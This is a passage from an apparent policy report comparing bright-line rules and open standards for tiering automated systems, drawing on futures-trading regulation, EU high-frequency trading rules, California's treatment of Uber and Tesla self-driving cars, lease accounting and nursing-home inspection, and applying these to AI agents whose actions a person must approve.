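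The threshold lowered the estimate from 420 firms to about 120. Mondaq's *CFTC approves revisions to proposed Reg AT* puts the number of newly registered firms at about 50. The CFTC could make this estimate before adopting the rule because exchanges gave it records of who had traded what in the first half of 2016, though some records named the broker instead of the trader.

The threshold was crude because it counted every contract equally, whatever its value. The CFTC accepted this to keep the calculation simple. Critics also objected that small traders can cause disruption, and that firms would adjust their trading to stay below any threshold.

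The answer to the first objection was to require brokers and exchanges to apply automatic checks to all electronic orders, including those from firms below the threshold. The threshold would therefore have determined only which firms had additional duties, and a firm that it missed would still have had its orders checked.

To prevent gaming, the revision combined a rule with a standard. The rule added together the trading of all companies under common control, so a firm that averaged 30,000 contracts a day could not escape registration by splitting itself into two companies with 15,000 each. The standard banned trading through several entities "for the purpose of evading" registration. It would have covered, for instance, an owner who closed one company halfway through the year and carried on with a new one. Officials can check compliance with the rule from ownership and trading records,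 but the standard requires them to judge a motive. A law on agents could use both against a firm that divides a large purchase among twenty agents with low spending limits.

### Source code and the cost of testing

The most heated objections concerned source code. The 2015 version would have required firms to keep their code available for inspection without a subpoena, under the CFTC's ordinary record-keeping rules. Trading firms regard their code as their most valuable secret. The CFTC replied that it had never meant to collect everyone's code, and the revision allowed access only with a subpoena or a special request approved by the commissioners.

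This did not satisfy the critics. The FIA, the futures industry's trade association, quoted one who wanted a promise that officials would read the code on the owner's premises or on computers without an internet connection (FIA, 2016). Others doubted that the code would be much use by itself and said log files were better evidence of how a system behaved in the market. The case for logs over code is even stronger for AI agents, because nobody can predict an agent's actions by reading the code around a language model.

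The CFTC estimated that a firm starting from nothing would spend $349,865 to meet the requirements on developing and testing software. Most of this would pay for the time of one project manager and three testers. The revision dropped a requirement to test all code on each exchange, so the CFTC expected the final cost to be lower.

These figures show how much the scope of a test matters to its cost:

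| Firms covered | Cost if every firm started from nothing |
|---|---|
| 120 (CFTC's estimate with the threshold) | $42 million |
| 420 (CFTC's estimate without it) | $147 million |
| 1,270 (the trade group's partial estimate without it) | $444 million |

The totals are far too high as forecasts because many firms already tested their software, but the ratio between them is informative. If the trade group was right, the threshold excluded at least nine-tenths of the firms and therefore removed most of the cost.

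### Withdrawal and replacement

In June 2020 the CFTC's commissioners voted 3–2 to abandon the proposed Regulation AT. *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) expressly rejected three of the proposal's policies: access to source code without a subpoena, detailed lists of risk controls, and registration based on a firm's "trading functionality, strategies, or market access methods".

In 2020 the CFTC voted against using functional tests for registration. Its chairman, Heath Tarbert, questioned the assumption that automated trading is inherently riskier than other electronic trading, rather than objecting that the tests were hard to apply. A person who types an extra zero can also disrupt a market. He added that a list of controls written in 2015 would have fixed them as they stood then, while trading volumes had since grown by more than half. The vote is weak evidence on the merits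 of such tests, because the CFTC had issued the original proposal unanimously and had different commissioners by 2020.

The replacement was much shorter. The CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) require each futures exchange to do three things:

1. Make rules for its traders to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions linked to electronic trading.
2. Apply automatic risk controls to all electronic orders before they can trade.
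3. Promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption.

An exchange complies if its rules and controls are "reasonably designed" for these purposes. The exchanges enforce their own rules against traders, for example by penalizing firms that send too many messages. The CFTC supervises the exchanges through examinations and reviews of their rules, and can take enforcement action or revoke a license.

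The principles apply to all electronic orders, whether a person or a program sends them. About 96 percent of trading on these exchanges is electronic, so hardly anybody has to decide whether a system is algorithmic, and a firm gains nothing by disguising its software. The drawback is that the CFTC gets no register of the largest automated traders.

### Why the commissioners disagreed

Tarbert argued that exchanges understand the risks better than the regulator does and lose business if their markets break down. Commissioner Brian Quintenz thought the exchanges already had suitable controls, so the principles would merely write existing practice into law while leaving exchanges room to improve it.

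Commissioner Rostin Behnam saw this as a reason to vote no. He complained that the rules in Regulation AT had taken up more than six pages, while the principles were three sentences long and did not define their key terms. He thought the principles required nothing new of exchanges for now, but gave the CFTC a "blank check" to demand more after the next accident. Both can be true because an exchange that satisfies the CFTC today cannot be sure that the same controls will count as reasonable later.

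Behnam's main example was from September and October 2019, when the data from activity in one interest-rate future reportedly increased tenfold. He argued that a rule requiring message limits might have prevented the increase. The exchange raised its penalties for excessive messages and began to disconnect repeat offenders, so Tarbert could point out that it had solved the problem without waiting for a new federal rule.

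Critics outside the CFTC doubted that exchanges would be strict with the traders who pay them fees. The CFTC responded by pointing to its 2019 case against the Options Clearing Corporation, a clearinghouse, for breaking similar principles. The case shows that the CFTC can enforce a principle, but firms may still be unable to tell in advance what a principle requires.

The final vote in December 2020 was 4–1, with Behnam dissenting again, according to *CFTC Electronic Trading Rules* (2020), a summary by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Dan Berkovitz had opposed abandoning Regulation AT but voted for the principles. In his *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading* (2020), he called them "an incremental step" and left open whether more would be necessary.

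### The EU's two lines

The EU's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, has two tiers for automated traders. The lower one depends on a functional test. A firm engages in algorithmic trading if a computer algorithm automatically sets any detail of an order, such as whether to place it or its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. The test excludes programs that only route orders to exchanges, process completed trades, or suggest trades that a person then carries out without an algorithm. Firms in this tier have to notify their supervisors, test and control their software, and answer questions about it.

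The upper tier is for high-frequency trading. A firm is in this tier if it also uses equipment that minimizes delay (such as a computer in the exchange's own building), has a system that handles individual orders without human intervention, and sends orders, quotes and cancellations at a high rate. It then needs authorization as an investment firm, even if it trades only with its own money, and must keep additional records.

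Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016), a firm meets the message-rate threshold if it sends an average of at least two messages per second for any one financial instrument on an exchange, or at least four per second across all instruments there. Only messages about frequently traded instruments count, and mainly those a firm sends when trading for itself.

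Suppose an exchange is open for eight and a half hours a day, or 30,600 seconds, and the average covers only those hours. The thresholds are then 61,200 messages a day in one share and 122,400 across all shares. The four firms below meet all the other conditions.

| Firm | Average messages per day | Rate per second | High-frequency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61,000 in one share | 1.99 | No |
| 2 | 61,400 in one share | 2.01 | Yes |
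| 3 | 40,000 in each of three shares | 1.31 per share, 3.92 in total | No |
| 4 | 41,000 in each of three shares | 1.34 per share, 4.02 in total | Yes |

Firm 2 could leave the tier by sending 400 fewer messages a day, which would make it no safer. It could also move a few orders to another exchange, because the test appears to treat each exchange separately.

Averages also obscure bursts. A firm that sent 200 messages per second for four minutes a day, and none otherwise, would average fewer than 1.6 per second. It would stay below the limit even though it sent messages at a hundred times that rate when it was most likely to overload the exchange.

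The test is at least easy to apply, because exchanges must give any firm that asks a monthly estimate of its message rate over the past year. A firm near the threshold therefore doesn't have to rely on its own count.

### Evidence from the EU's review

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national supervisors, collected evidence on both tiers. According to its *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021), supervisors in the 18 countries that supplied figures had received 246 notifications of algorithmic trading from domestic firms. High-frequency trading accounted for about 60 percent of share trading volume in 2018 and 2019.

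Yet no firm had needed authorization solely because of high-frequency trading. This did not surprise ESMA, because a firm that trades so fast will normally be a member of an exchange or have direct electronic access to one, and either already required authorization. The message-rate threshold was therefore redundant for deciding who needed authorization, though it still determined who had to keep the additional records.

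About half of the respondents to ESMA's consultation were broadly satisfied with the definition of high-frequency trading. Many others thought it covered too many firms, including some that trade for themselves only to offset risks from their customers' business. A few wanted it to cover more, arguing that a fast program is no safer when it trades for a customer. ESMA left the numerical thresholds unchanged, though some respondents had suggested updating them regularly and others had preferred fixed ones they could plan around.

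It was more critical of the rule that any firm with direct electronic access needs authorization. It concluded that full authorization costs more than it is worth for firms that trade only with their own money, because the broker that provides the access already has to monitor their trading. It proposed dropping the requirement, and every respondent agreed. The message-rate threshold would then matter more, because some fast traders would need authorization for no other reason.

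The rule about direct access also had gaps. It did not apply to firms from outside the EU, and it covered a broker's customer but not that customer's own customers, even when their orders used the same connection. A firm could therefore fall outside the rule, with the same software, by trading through a broker's customer instead of directly through the broker. Firms also use such chains to avoid the expense of joining many exchanges, so the arrangement is not necessarily an attempt to evade the rule.

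Even with bright-line rules, national supervisors came to differ over matters such as testing, governance and automatic checks on orders, which led ESMA (2026) to issue a briefing on February 26. The rules determine which firms have duties, but supervisors still have to judge whether a firm's tests are good enough.

### AI agents that trade or pay

The same briefing makes it harder to avoid the lower tier by adding a person. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* explains that trading remains algorithmic despite human intervention if an algorithm sets any detail of the order other than where to send it. An AI agent that proposes a price and quantity would probably still meet the definition if a trader approved them with one click. An agent that only recommends a share could fall outside it.

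The definition therefore covered AI agents years before they began to trade, because it depends on what the software decides and not on how it works. The European Commission's regulation fits them less well where it describes automated systems that make decisions "according to pre-determined parameters". A firm could argue that an agent that invents its own strategy has no such parameters, but the argument is weak because the agent clearly acts with little human intervention. The EU's rules do not mention AI, but in a non-binding briefing ESMA says it expects firms to consider AI's influence in their annual self-assessments, according to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*.

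American regulators are at an earlier stage. On October 28, 2026, the CFTC held a public forum on whether and how its rules apply when autonomous agents trade for someone. The agenda listed topics but no proposals, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026). Chairman Michael Selig asked who is accountable for software that trades cryptocurrency for its users, and gave the example of a refrigerator that invests its owner's digital coins. Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that he also asked the industry for advice.

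The refrigerator would be hard to regulate under either American approach. Its owner would trade far fewer than 20,000 contracts a day, and the Electronic Trading Risk Principles would not apply if the coins never passed through a futures exchange.

In November, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its expectations for AI agents in financial services. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The wider audience makes sense because the company that builds a payment agent may not be a financial firm. Singapore's SAFR, by contrast, puts its checkpoint inside financial institutions.

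### Exchanges see every order

The American and European approaches both rely on the exchange, which can identify the member that sent each order, reject an order in a fraction of a second, and disconnect a firm whose software misbehaves. A threshold of 20,000 contracts or two messages per second is easy to check only because the exchange already counts both.

Few other places where agents act have an equivalent of the exchange. A shopping agent may buy from a hundred online retailers, none of which sees its purchases elsewhere or necessarily knows that the customer is software. A payment company comes closest, because it records every payment it handles and can refuse one. It could tell a regulator which agents spend more than a certain amount each month, if the agents identified themselves. But it would not learn about an agent that deletes a database or sends a false tip to the police.

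Contracts and messages are also standard units, so adding them up gives a rough measure of a firm's presence in a market. An AI agent's actions have no common unit. An agent that sends 50,000 routine emails a day may be harmless, while another could erase a hospital's records with one command.

The CFTC debated whether to supervise 120 specialized companies or perhaps a few thousand, most with their own programmers and compliance staff. A transaction test for AI agents could cover many more firms, including any small business that gives an agent a payment card. For most such businesses, testing on the scale of the CFTC's $349,865 estimate would cost far more than the agent could ever save.

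## Driving automation: avoiding a tier by keeping a human supervisor

A business that cannot afford such testing will look for a lighter tier. If an agent can qualify for that tier by having a human supervisor, the cheapest option is to name one. Carmakers have had a similar option for a decade. California regulates self-driving cars much more closely than cars that assist a driver, and putting a person behind the wheel can make it hard to tell which kind a car is.

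### Levels that the manufacturer assigns

California's rules rely on six levels from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the levels by whether a person or the system does each part of the driving.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over if the system cannot continue |
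|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | A person, when the car asks |
| 4 | System | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

The most important line for regulators is between Levels 2 and 3, though a car at each level might drive identically for an hour. At Level 2, the driver must supervise constantly and be ready to act at once. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under stated conditions, such as slow freeway traffic. The person can stop watching the road but must respond to an alert to take over.

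The manufacturer assigns a driving feature's level according to what it designed the feature to do and what it tells the user to do. An inspector cannot determine the level with a road test, and SAE International describes the levels as "assigned, rather than measured" because no complete set of tests could verify them. A Level 2 feature remains Level 2 even if the user, who is still the driver, ignores the road. The same is true of the autonomy levels for software agents, which also describe the user's intended role.

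This makes sense for a technical vocabulary, since engineers need to name what they are building before it works. SAE's document imposes no requirements by itself. But when a law uses the levels, what a manufacturer says about its own design can determine which duties the manufacturer has.

SAE does rule out one way of exploiting this. A feature designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 during road tests, even if a test driver has to supervise it.

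### Uber's 16 cars

Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco on December 14, 2016. The same day, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered it to stop until it had a testing permit, according to Fortune's *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars* (2016). A permit cost $150, and holders had to report accidents and how often a person took control from the system. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog suspected that Uber did not want the public to see those reports.

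State law defined autonomous technology as technology that can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". Fortune (2016) reported on December 16 that Uber's Anthony Levandowski argued the company's cars could not do this. Two technicians sat in the front seats of each car to watch it.

The DMV disagreed. On December 21 it revoked the registrations of 16 cars because Uber had not marked them as test vehicles (Schneider, 2016, *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations*). Uber ended the trial, so no court considered Uber's reading of the law.

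The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith criticized that reading at the time and repeated his reasons in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (Smith, 2021). The law has a category for testing autonomous vehicles with a driver on board. If the driver's presence meant that a car was not autonomous, the category would be empty. Smith also distinguishes being able to drive alone from being able to do so safely. A test car may have only the first ability, which is why it has a test driver.

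An earlier version of the state's rules, the *Adopted Regulatory Text*, rules out Uber's argument because it defines a test vehicle as one that needs a person to supervise it continuously. It also excludes driver assistance systems that cannot do all the driving without someone's "constant control or active monitoring". These descriptions are very close, so a car that needs constant supervision could be an autonomous vehicle under test or an ordinary car with driver assistance, depending largely on what its maker is trying to build.

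### Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla sells a feature called Full Self-Driving, which steers, brakes and changes lanes on city streets and freeways, and classes it as Level 2. According to Electrek, Tesla answered the DMV's questions about a test version in December 2020 and asked for an exemption from the reports on autonomous testing because a driver had to supervise the car at all times. The DMV accepted this.

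The DMV had also tried the feature at a demonstration in November 2020, where the car could not safely do all the driving on its own. After consulting experts at the University of California, Berkeley, the DMV concluded that the feature was Level 2. This account comes from a letter quoted in TechStory's *California regulator revisiting Tesla's Full Self-Driving beta software*. The reasoning is awkward because it puts a system in a lighter tier for driving badly, and it fits poorly with SAE's principle that poor performance does not change a level.

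In January 2022, after pressure from a state senator, the California DMV said it was reconsidering how it regulated Tesla's public self-driving test. If the cars had been classified as autonomous, Tesla would have had to disclose every crash they had on public roads, even those under manual control (Claims Journal, *California DMV Reviewing Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test*, 2022).

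Smith thought Tesla already belonged in the autonomous tier. He agreed that the feature worked like driver assistance, which he called its functional level. But Tesla hoped it would become full automation, which he called its aspirational level. Tesla was using selected customers to develop it, much as Uber had used technicians. In 2016 Smith had distinguished the two companies, partly because Tesla did not then call its cars self-driving and its customers were mainly trying to get somewhere.

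If supervision were the reason for the lighter tier, Uber would have had a stronger claim to it than Tesla, because Uber paid two people per car to watch the road, while Tesla relied on its customers to do so.

The classification also affects Tesla's ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area, which uses human drivers with the feature switched on. Tesla (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, that Level 2 cars fall outside its autonomous-vehicle programs. A commission official agreed that those programs' reporting duties do not apply to Tesla, according to EVXL's *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026). Waymo and Zoox, which run autonomous taxis, must report the location of each trip, the miles they drive, and every time a car is stuck for more than two minutes or needs remote help.

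### The marketing case

California did act against Tesla, but over its advertising. From May 2021, Tesla's website used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV filed accusations in November 2023, and an administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025. The judge found the names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days.

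On December 16, 2025, the California DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot". On February 17, 2026, the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using the name in its California marketing and would keep both licenses. Tesla had already added "Supervised" to the name "Full Self-Driving". On February 13, Tesla sued to overturn the ruling, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*.

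The outcome strengthened Tesla's place in the lighter tier. The advertising was misleading because the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles, and Tesla gives the same reason for not needing a permit. The remedy brought its marketing into line with Level 2. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, by contrast, marketing is part of the evidence used to classify a system, so overstating a product's autonomy could move it into a heavier tier.

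### California's 2026 rules

The California DMV adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on April 28, 2026. A manufacturer of ordinary-sized cars must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for commercial deployment (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). It must also report collisions, system failures and hard braking, and submit a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe.

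Under the definitions in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, having a person monitor a car and take over when necessary does not affect whether it is an autonomous test vehicle. An autonomous vehicle is one "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Level 3, 4 or 5, and the DMV may use any relevant information to decide this, including demonstrations and media reports. This moves the test toward an open standard and toward Smith's aspirational level.

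Tesla has supplied some evidence of its goal. It plans to offer customers an unsupervised version in the second quarter of 2027, limited to the zones where its robotaxis operate, according to *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026). But the same definition also says that the vehicle "is capable of" operating without monitoring. Tesla could reply that its current feature can't do this, and that the unsupervised version is a separate feature with its own level.

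The feature was still Level 2 in August 2026, although some owners used it for 95 percent of their trips (TechSpot, *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*, 2026). The utilities commission has not made the gap a priority either. A proposed decision of September 4, *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), covers permits, airports and vehicles without driver controls, but not reporting by Level 2 services.

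### Four hundred approvals a day

Suppose a law puts an agent in a lighter tier if a person approves each of its actions. The numbers in this example are invented. Agent E, the coding agent with write access to a live database, proposes 400 changes a day, or 8,000 in a month of 20 working days. One percent of them, 80 a month, would damage records. An engineer who checks each change carefully takes three minutes per change and catches 80 percent of the harmful ones. An engineer who only glances at each change takes nine seconds and catches 10 percent.

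| Arrangement | Review time per day | Harmful changes that get through per month | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | None | 80 | Heavier |
| Approval at a glance | 1 hour | 72 | Lighter |
| Careful approval | 20 hours | 16 | Lighter |

The firm qualifies for the lighter tier with one hour of clicking, which prevents only eight harmful changes a month. Another 19 hours would prevent 56 more but bring no further legal relief. The records would show 8,000 changes and a human decision on each, whether the firm spent one hour or 20.

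This can happen even if the firm doesn't intend it. An engineer may review requests carefully at first, then approve them faster after seeing hundreds of harmless ones. Data on experienced users who let Claude Code approve everything automatically suggests that people tire of being asked.

### Checking the reviewers

The regulator could easily measure review time, because the approval software can record when a request appears and when someone answers it. If someone approves a change in nine seconds when it takes a minute to read, that is good evidence that nobody read it. A long review time is much weaker evidence that someone did, since the engineer may have been doing something else. If the law set a minimum of three minutes, firms could disable the approval button until the time was up, and people would wait without reading. Review time is therefore better for finding cases to inspect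 than for deciding the tier.

Planted errors come closer to measuring whether the reviewer catches harmful requests. Someone inserts harmful requests among the real ones, the software blocks the planted ones from running, and the regulator checks how many the reviewer rejects. Airports similarly add fake images of weapons to X-ray scans of baggage.

The pass mark should allow for chance. Suppose reviewers see 20 planted errors and must catch 16, or 80 percent. A reviewer who catches 80 percent in the long run would still fail about 37 percent of the time. With a pass mark of 14, that reviewer would pass about 91 percent of the time, while one who catches only half of all errors would pass about 6 percent of the time. The firm should not write the errors itself, because it could make them obvious, but an outsider may not know the database well enough to invent realistic ones. Reviewers could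 also learn to recognize the planted requests and pass while missing real errors.

A simpler answer is to ignore human involvement when classifying, as the EU does for listed uses and California does for test vehicles. Agent E would then be in the heavier tier under all three arrangements. Officials would not have to judge whether anyone was paying attention, and the firm would gain nothing by adding a nominal reviewer.

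### Credit for real supervision

The argument against ignoring supervision is that it can prevent harm. In the example, careful approval prevents 64 of the 80 harmful changes. If a firm gets no credit for this, it may decide not to pay for 20 hours of review a day, and the law would then have made the agent more dangerous.

Tesla makes a version of this argument when it says that drivers using its supervised feature are seven times less likely to have an accident. The figure is weak support for a lighter tier because drivers choose when to switch the feature on and may use it on easier trips. It also compares the feature with ordinary driving, whereas measuring what supervision contributes would require comparing the same software with and without an attentive driver.

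California's permit rules suggest a compromise. A company testing autonomous cars needs a permit whether or not a test driver is in the seat, though the kind of permit differs. Having a driver changes the duties within the tier but does not take the car out of it. Agent E could likewise stay in the upper tier but need less testing before release, as long as its reviewers kept passing a test with planted errors. If they began to fail, the full duties would return without a dispute over the agent's classification.

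Human supervision would work better for software than for cars in some respects. An agent's request can wait until someone has read it, whereas a driver may have only a second to notice that the car is heading for a cyclist. The approval software also records each decision, while a carmaker needs a camera or sensors to tell whether a driver is paying attention.

In other respects approvers are less reliable than drivers. A driver watches one car, holds a license, and is likely to be hurt in a crash. An approver may handle requests from a dozen agents, needs no qualification, and might never learn that a change they approved corrupted a customer's records.

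## Lease accounting and nursing-home inspection: measured effects of rules and standards

Uber and Tesla both argued that a human supervisor kept their cars in a lighter tier, but two cases are too few to tell how common such arguments are or whether a vaguer test would have worked better. Lease accounting offers more evidence because American companies applied a bright-line rule for about 40 years, while companies in many other countries applied an open standard with the same aim. Nursing-home inspection allows a similar comparison of how consistently officials apply the law. More recently, researchers have had AI models apply legal rules and standards, and such models might one day sort agents into tiers.

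### A lease at 89 percent

A company that needs a machine can borrow money to buy it, or it can lease it. A long lease is very like a loan, because the company gets most of the machine's useful life and owes fixed payments for years. Under SFAS 13, an American accounting standard from 1976, a company had to treat a lease as a purchase with borrowed money if it met any of these conditions:

- The company owns the asset at the end of the lease.
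- The company can buy the asset at a bargain price.
- The lease lasts at least 75 percent of the asset's expected life.
- The present value of the payments is at least 90 percent of the asset's value.

A lease that met one of the tests was a "capital lease", and the company put both the asset and the debt on its balance sheet. Any other lease was an "operating lease", for which the company recorded the rent each year and mentioned the future payments only in a footnote.

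Suppose a machine is worth $1,000,000 and should last ten years. A company leases it for seven years, or 70 percent of its life, and pays at the end of each year. Present value is what those future payments are worth today at a given interest rate.

| Yearly payment | Interest rate | Present value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $172,865 | 8% | $900,000 | Capital lease |
| $170,944 | 8% | $890,000 | Operating lease |
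| $170,944 | 7.5% | $905,000 | Capital lease |

Lowering the payment by $1,921 a year keeps about $900,000 of debt off the balance sheet. For a company with $2 million in assets and $1 million in debts, a capital lease would raise debts from 50 to about 65 percent of assets, which might violate its loan agreement with its bank. The company therefore has a good reason to ask for a lease at 89 percent, even though it will use and pay for the machine almost the same way.

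The last row has the same payments as the one above it. The 90 percent line was exact, but companies usually had to estimate the interest rate and the asset's life and value. A company could cross the line by changing an estimate, without renegotiating the lease. A test for agents based on a spending limit would be less vulnerable, because the limit is a setting that an inspector can read, but one based on "expected losses above $10,000" would have the same weakness as the lease test.

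### Measuring the effect of the line

On June 15, 2005, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) released a staff report on obligations that companies kept off their balance sheets. Congress had ordered the report after a series of accounting scandals. Extrapolating from a sample, the staff estimated that American public companies owed about $1.25 trillion under operating leases. According to a summary by Cydney Posner of the law firm Cooley, the staff complained of deals that "approach, but do not cross" the line.

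The estimate includes ordinary short leases on shops and offices that nobody designed around the 90 percent test, so it does not measure gaming. It also adds up future payments without discounting them to present value, as the magazine CFO noted. In the example above, the payments at 89 percent add up to almost $1.2 million, about a third more than their present value.

In an experiment reported in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) tested the effect of a bright line by having nearly 100 American financial executives classify hypothetical leases under a more or less precise standard. Those with the less precise standard were less inclined to keep the lease off the balance sheet. Brattle's *How Principles Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation* (2017) suggests that they may have feared lawsuits. An executive can defend a lease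 at 89 percent by pointing to the number, but under a vaguer standard may have to persuade a court that the lease was not really a purchase.

The evidence from company accounts is mixed. *Financial Reporting Outcomes under Rules-Based and Principles-Based Accounting Standards* (Collins and colleagues, 2012) compared large companies using the American rule with large companies using the international standard from 2007 to 2009. The international standard had no percentages and classified leases by whether they transferred substantially all the risks and rewards of ownership. As in the experiment, American companies were more likely to report operating leases. But *The standard-setters' toolkit*, a study of retail and transportation companies in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, found that leaving out the bright lines did not materially increase the number of leases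 on balance sheets.

One possible reason for the difference is that the experiment gave everyone a doubtful case, whereas most real leases may be clear cases. Another possible reason is that a standard's effect depends on who audits the accounts. Jamal and Tan (2010), in *Joint Effects of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Standards and Auditor Type*, gave experienced financial managers a reason to keep a lease off the balance sheet, and varied both the standard and the type of auditor. The vaguer standard restrained the managers mainly when the auditor also cared about principles. An open standard for agents may likewise deter little if the reviewing official accepts any agent without a payment tool.

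### How the old percentages survived

American and international standards that took effect for public companies in 2019 put nearly all leases longer than 12 months on the balance sheet. Leases at 89 percent and 90 percent now both create a recorded debt, so a company gains much less by staying below 90 percent.

The American standard, ASC 842, still has two classes of lease because the class affects how a company spreads the cost over time. It replaced the old percentages with vaguer phrases, such as a "major part" of the asset's life and "substantially all" of its value. Under its official guidance, however, one reasonable approach is to treat 75 percent as a major part and 90 percent as substantially all, so companies can still safely use the old numbers. Accountants had long used them as informal guides under the international standard too, which may help explain why leaving them out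 of the text made little difference in some countries.

Compliance advisers could similarly reduce an open standard for agents to a few familiar checks, and keep asking whether the agent can buy things or run code.

The 2019 reform created new boundaries that companies can exploit. A company can keep a lease off its balance sheet by signing for 12 months and renewing, although it has to count any renewal it is reasonably certain to make. Payments that depend on sales or use mostly stay out of the recorded debt, so a shop can reduce that debt by agreeing to pay a share of its revenue as rent. Still, the reform reduced the reward for avoiding the old boundary by making the two classes of lease more alike. Lawmakers could do something similar for AI agents by requiring every agent to register. This is easier in accounting, where the extra duty is mainly to record a number. Requiring six months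 of testing for every agent would also remove the reward for avoidance, but it would be far too expensive.

### Thirty-one standards and hundreds of rules

In accounting, the main worry is that companies will exploit a precise rule. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) found that officials inspecting nursing homes do not necessarily apply precise rules more consistently than vague standards.

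American nursing homes had to comply with hundreds of detailed federal requirements as well as state rules. Australian homes had to meet 31 broad standards about results for residents, such as whether the home was homelike. The Braithwaites and their colleagues accompanied inspectors in both countries. In Australia, they also had a second person rate homes independently, and these ratings agreed closely with the official ones, even on standards that look very subjective. In the United States, which rules inspectors enforced varied a good deal between inspectors and between states.

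Braithwaite and Braithwaite describe a "reliability paradox" in which splitting a vague standard into precise rules can make each part more reliable but the whole less reliable. No inspector can check hundreds of rules in one visit, so each concentrates on a few favorites, which vary between inspectors.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are 500 rules, each so clear that any two inspectors who check it will agree, and each inspector has time to check only 100, chosen at random. If a home breaks one rule, there is a 4 percent chance that both inspectors will find the violation and a 36 percent chance that at least one will. So when at least one inspector finds the violation, both find it only one time in nine. Inspectors who rated all 31 broad standards and disagreed about one rating in ten would look far more consistent.

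Detailed rules can also lead to ritualism, a central theme of *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007), which adds England to the comparison. A ritualistic home complies with rules but loses sight of their purpose. For example, staff can meet a rule on attendance at activities by wheeling sleeping residents into the room. The engineer who approves 400 database changes a day at a glance is doing much the same thing.

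The comparison has several weaknesses:

- **Other differences between the countries.** American inspection was more adversarial and more likely to end up in court. Australia had a smaller, newer program whose inspectors could more easily develop a common understanding. These differences may explain part of the result.
- **Unequal evidence.** The Australian figures came from a dedicated test with a second rater. The American evidence relied more on observation, so the two countries' levels of agreement are not directly comparable.
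- **Agreement by chance.** If inspectors rate a standard as "met" in 90 percent of homes, two people who assign ratings at random in that proportion will agree 82 percent of the time.
- **Consistency without accuracy.** Two inspectors can agree that a home is good and both be wrong. Braithwaite and Braithwaite themselves distinguish reliability from validity, which is whether a rating measures what it is supposed to measure.

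The study is stronger evidence against having too many rules than against having precise ones. The paradox does not arise with a one-question functional test, because the official has no questions to choose among. It is much more likely to affect a register like GovTech's, which lists dozens of risks and controls, if auditors have time to check only some of them. A regulator who wanted an open standard could use the Australian method of asking a few broad questions and requiring an answer to each.

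But the high agreement in Australia may not carry over to AI agents. An inspector can walk through a nursing home, smell the corridors and talk to residents. An official judging whether an agent could cause serious harm has to imagine an event that may never have happened, often from documents the provider wrote.

### Casey and Niblett's prediction

If an AI model could apply a standard consistently and with little effort, much of the case for rules would disappear. The legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predicted in 2016 that the distinction between rules and standards would fade for this reason. They expected lawmakers to state only an aim, such as safe roads, and software to turn it into an instruction for each situation, as clear as a rule and as well fitted to the case as a standard. For example, a driver might see a speed limit calculated for that driver, road and weather.

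A provider might submit a description of an agent's tools, permissions and setting and receive a tier within seconds. Under the earlier cost model, applying a standard would then cost almost nothing, and its error rate would matter most.

In *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, Rane (2024) doubts the prediction and warns against letting algorithms decide guilt. The warning applies less to tiering, because a tier sets how closely a product is supervised and can be corrected later. The objection that models cannot understand legal standards is also weaker now. Nay tested OpenAI's models on court decisions about fiduciary duty, the obligation to act in someone else's interest. A 2020 model was right 27 percent of the time, worse than guessing, and the company's latest model in January 2023 was right 78 percent of the time.

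### Sixty-one judges and GPT-5

The most direct comparison of people and models began with an experiment in which Klerman and Spamann (2022, *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*) gave 61 American federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. The choice mattered because the injured passenger's pain and suffering came to $750,000, and Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 while Nebraska law did not.

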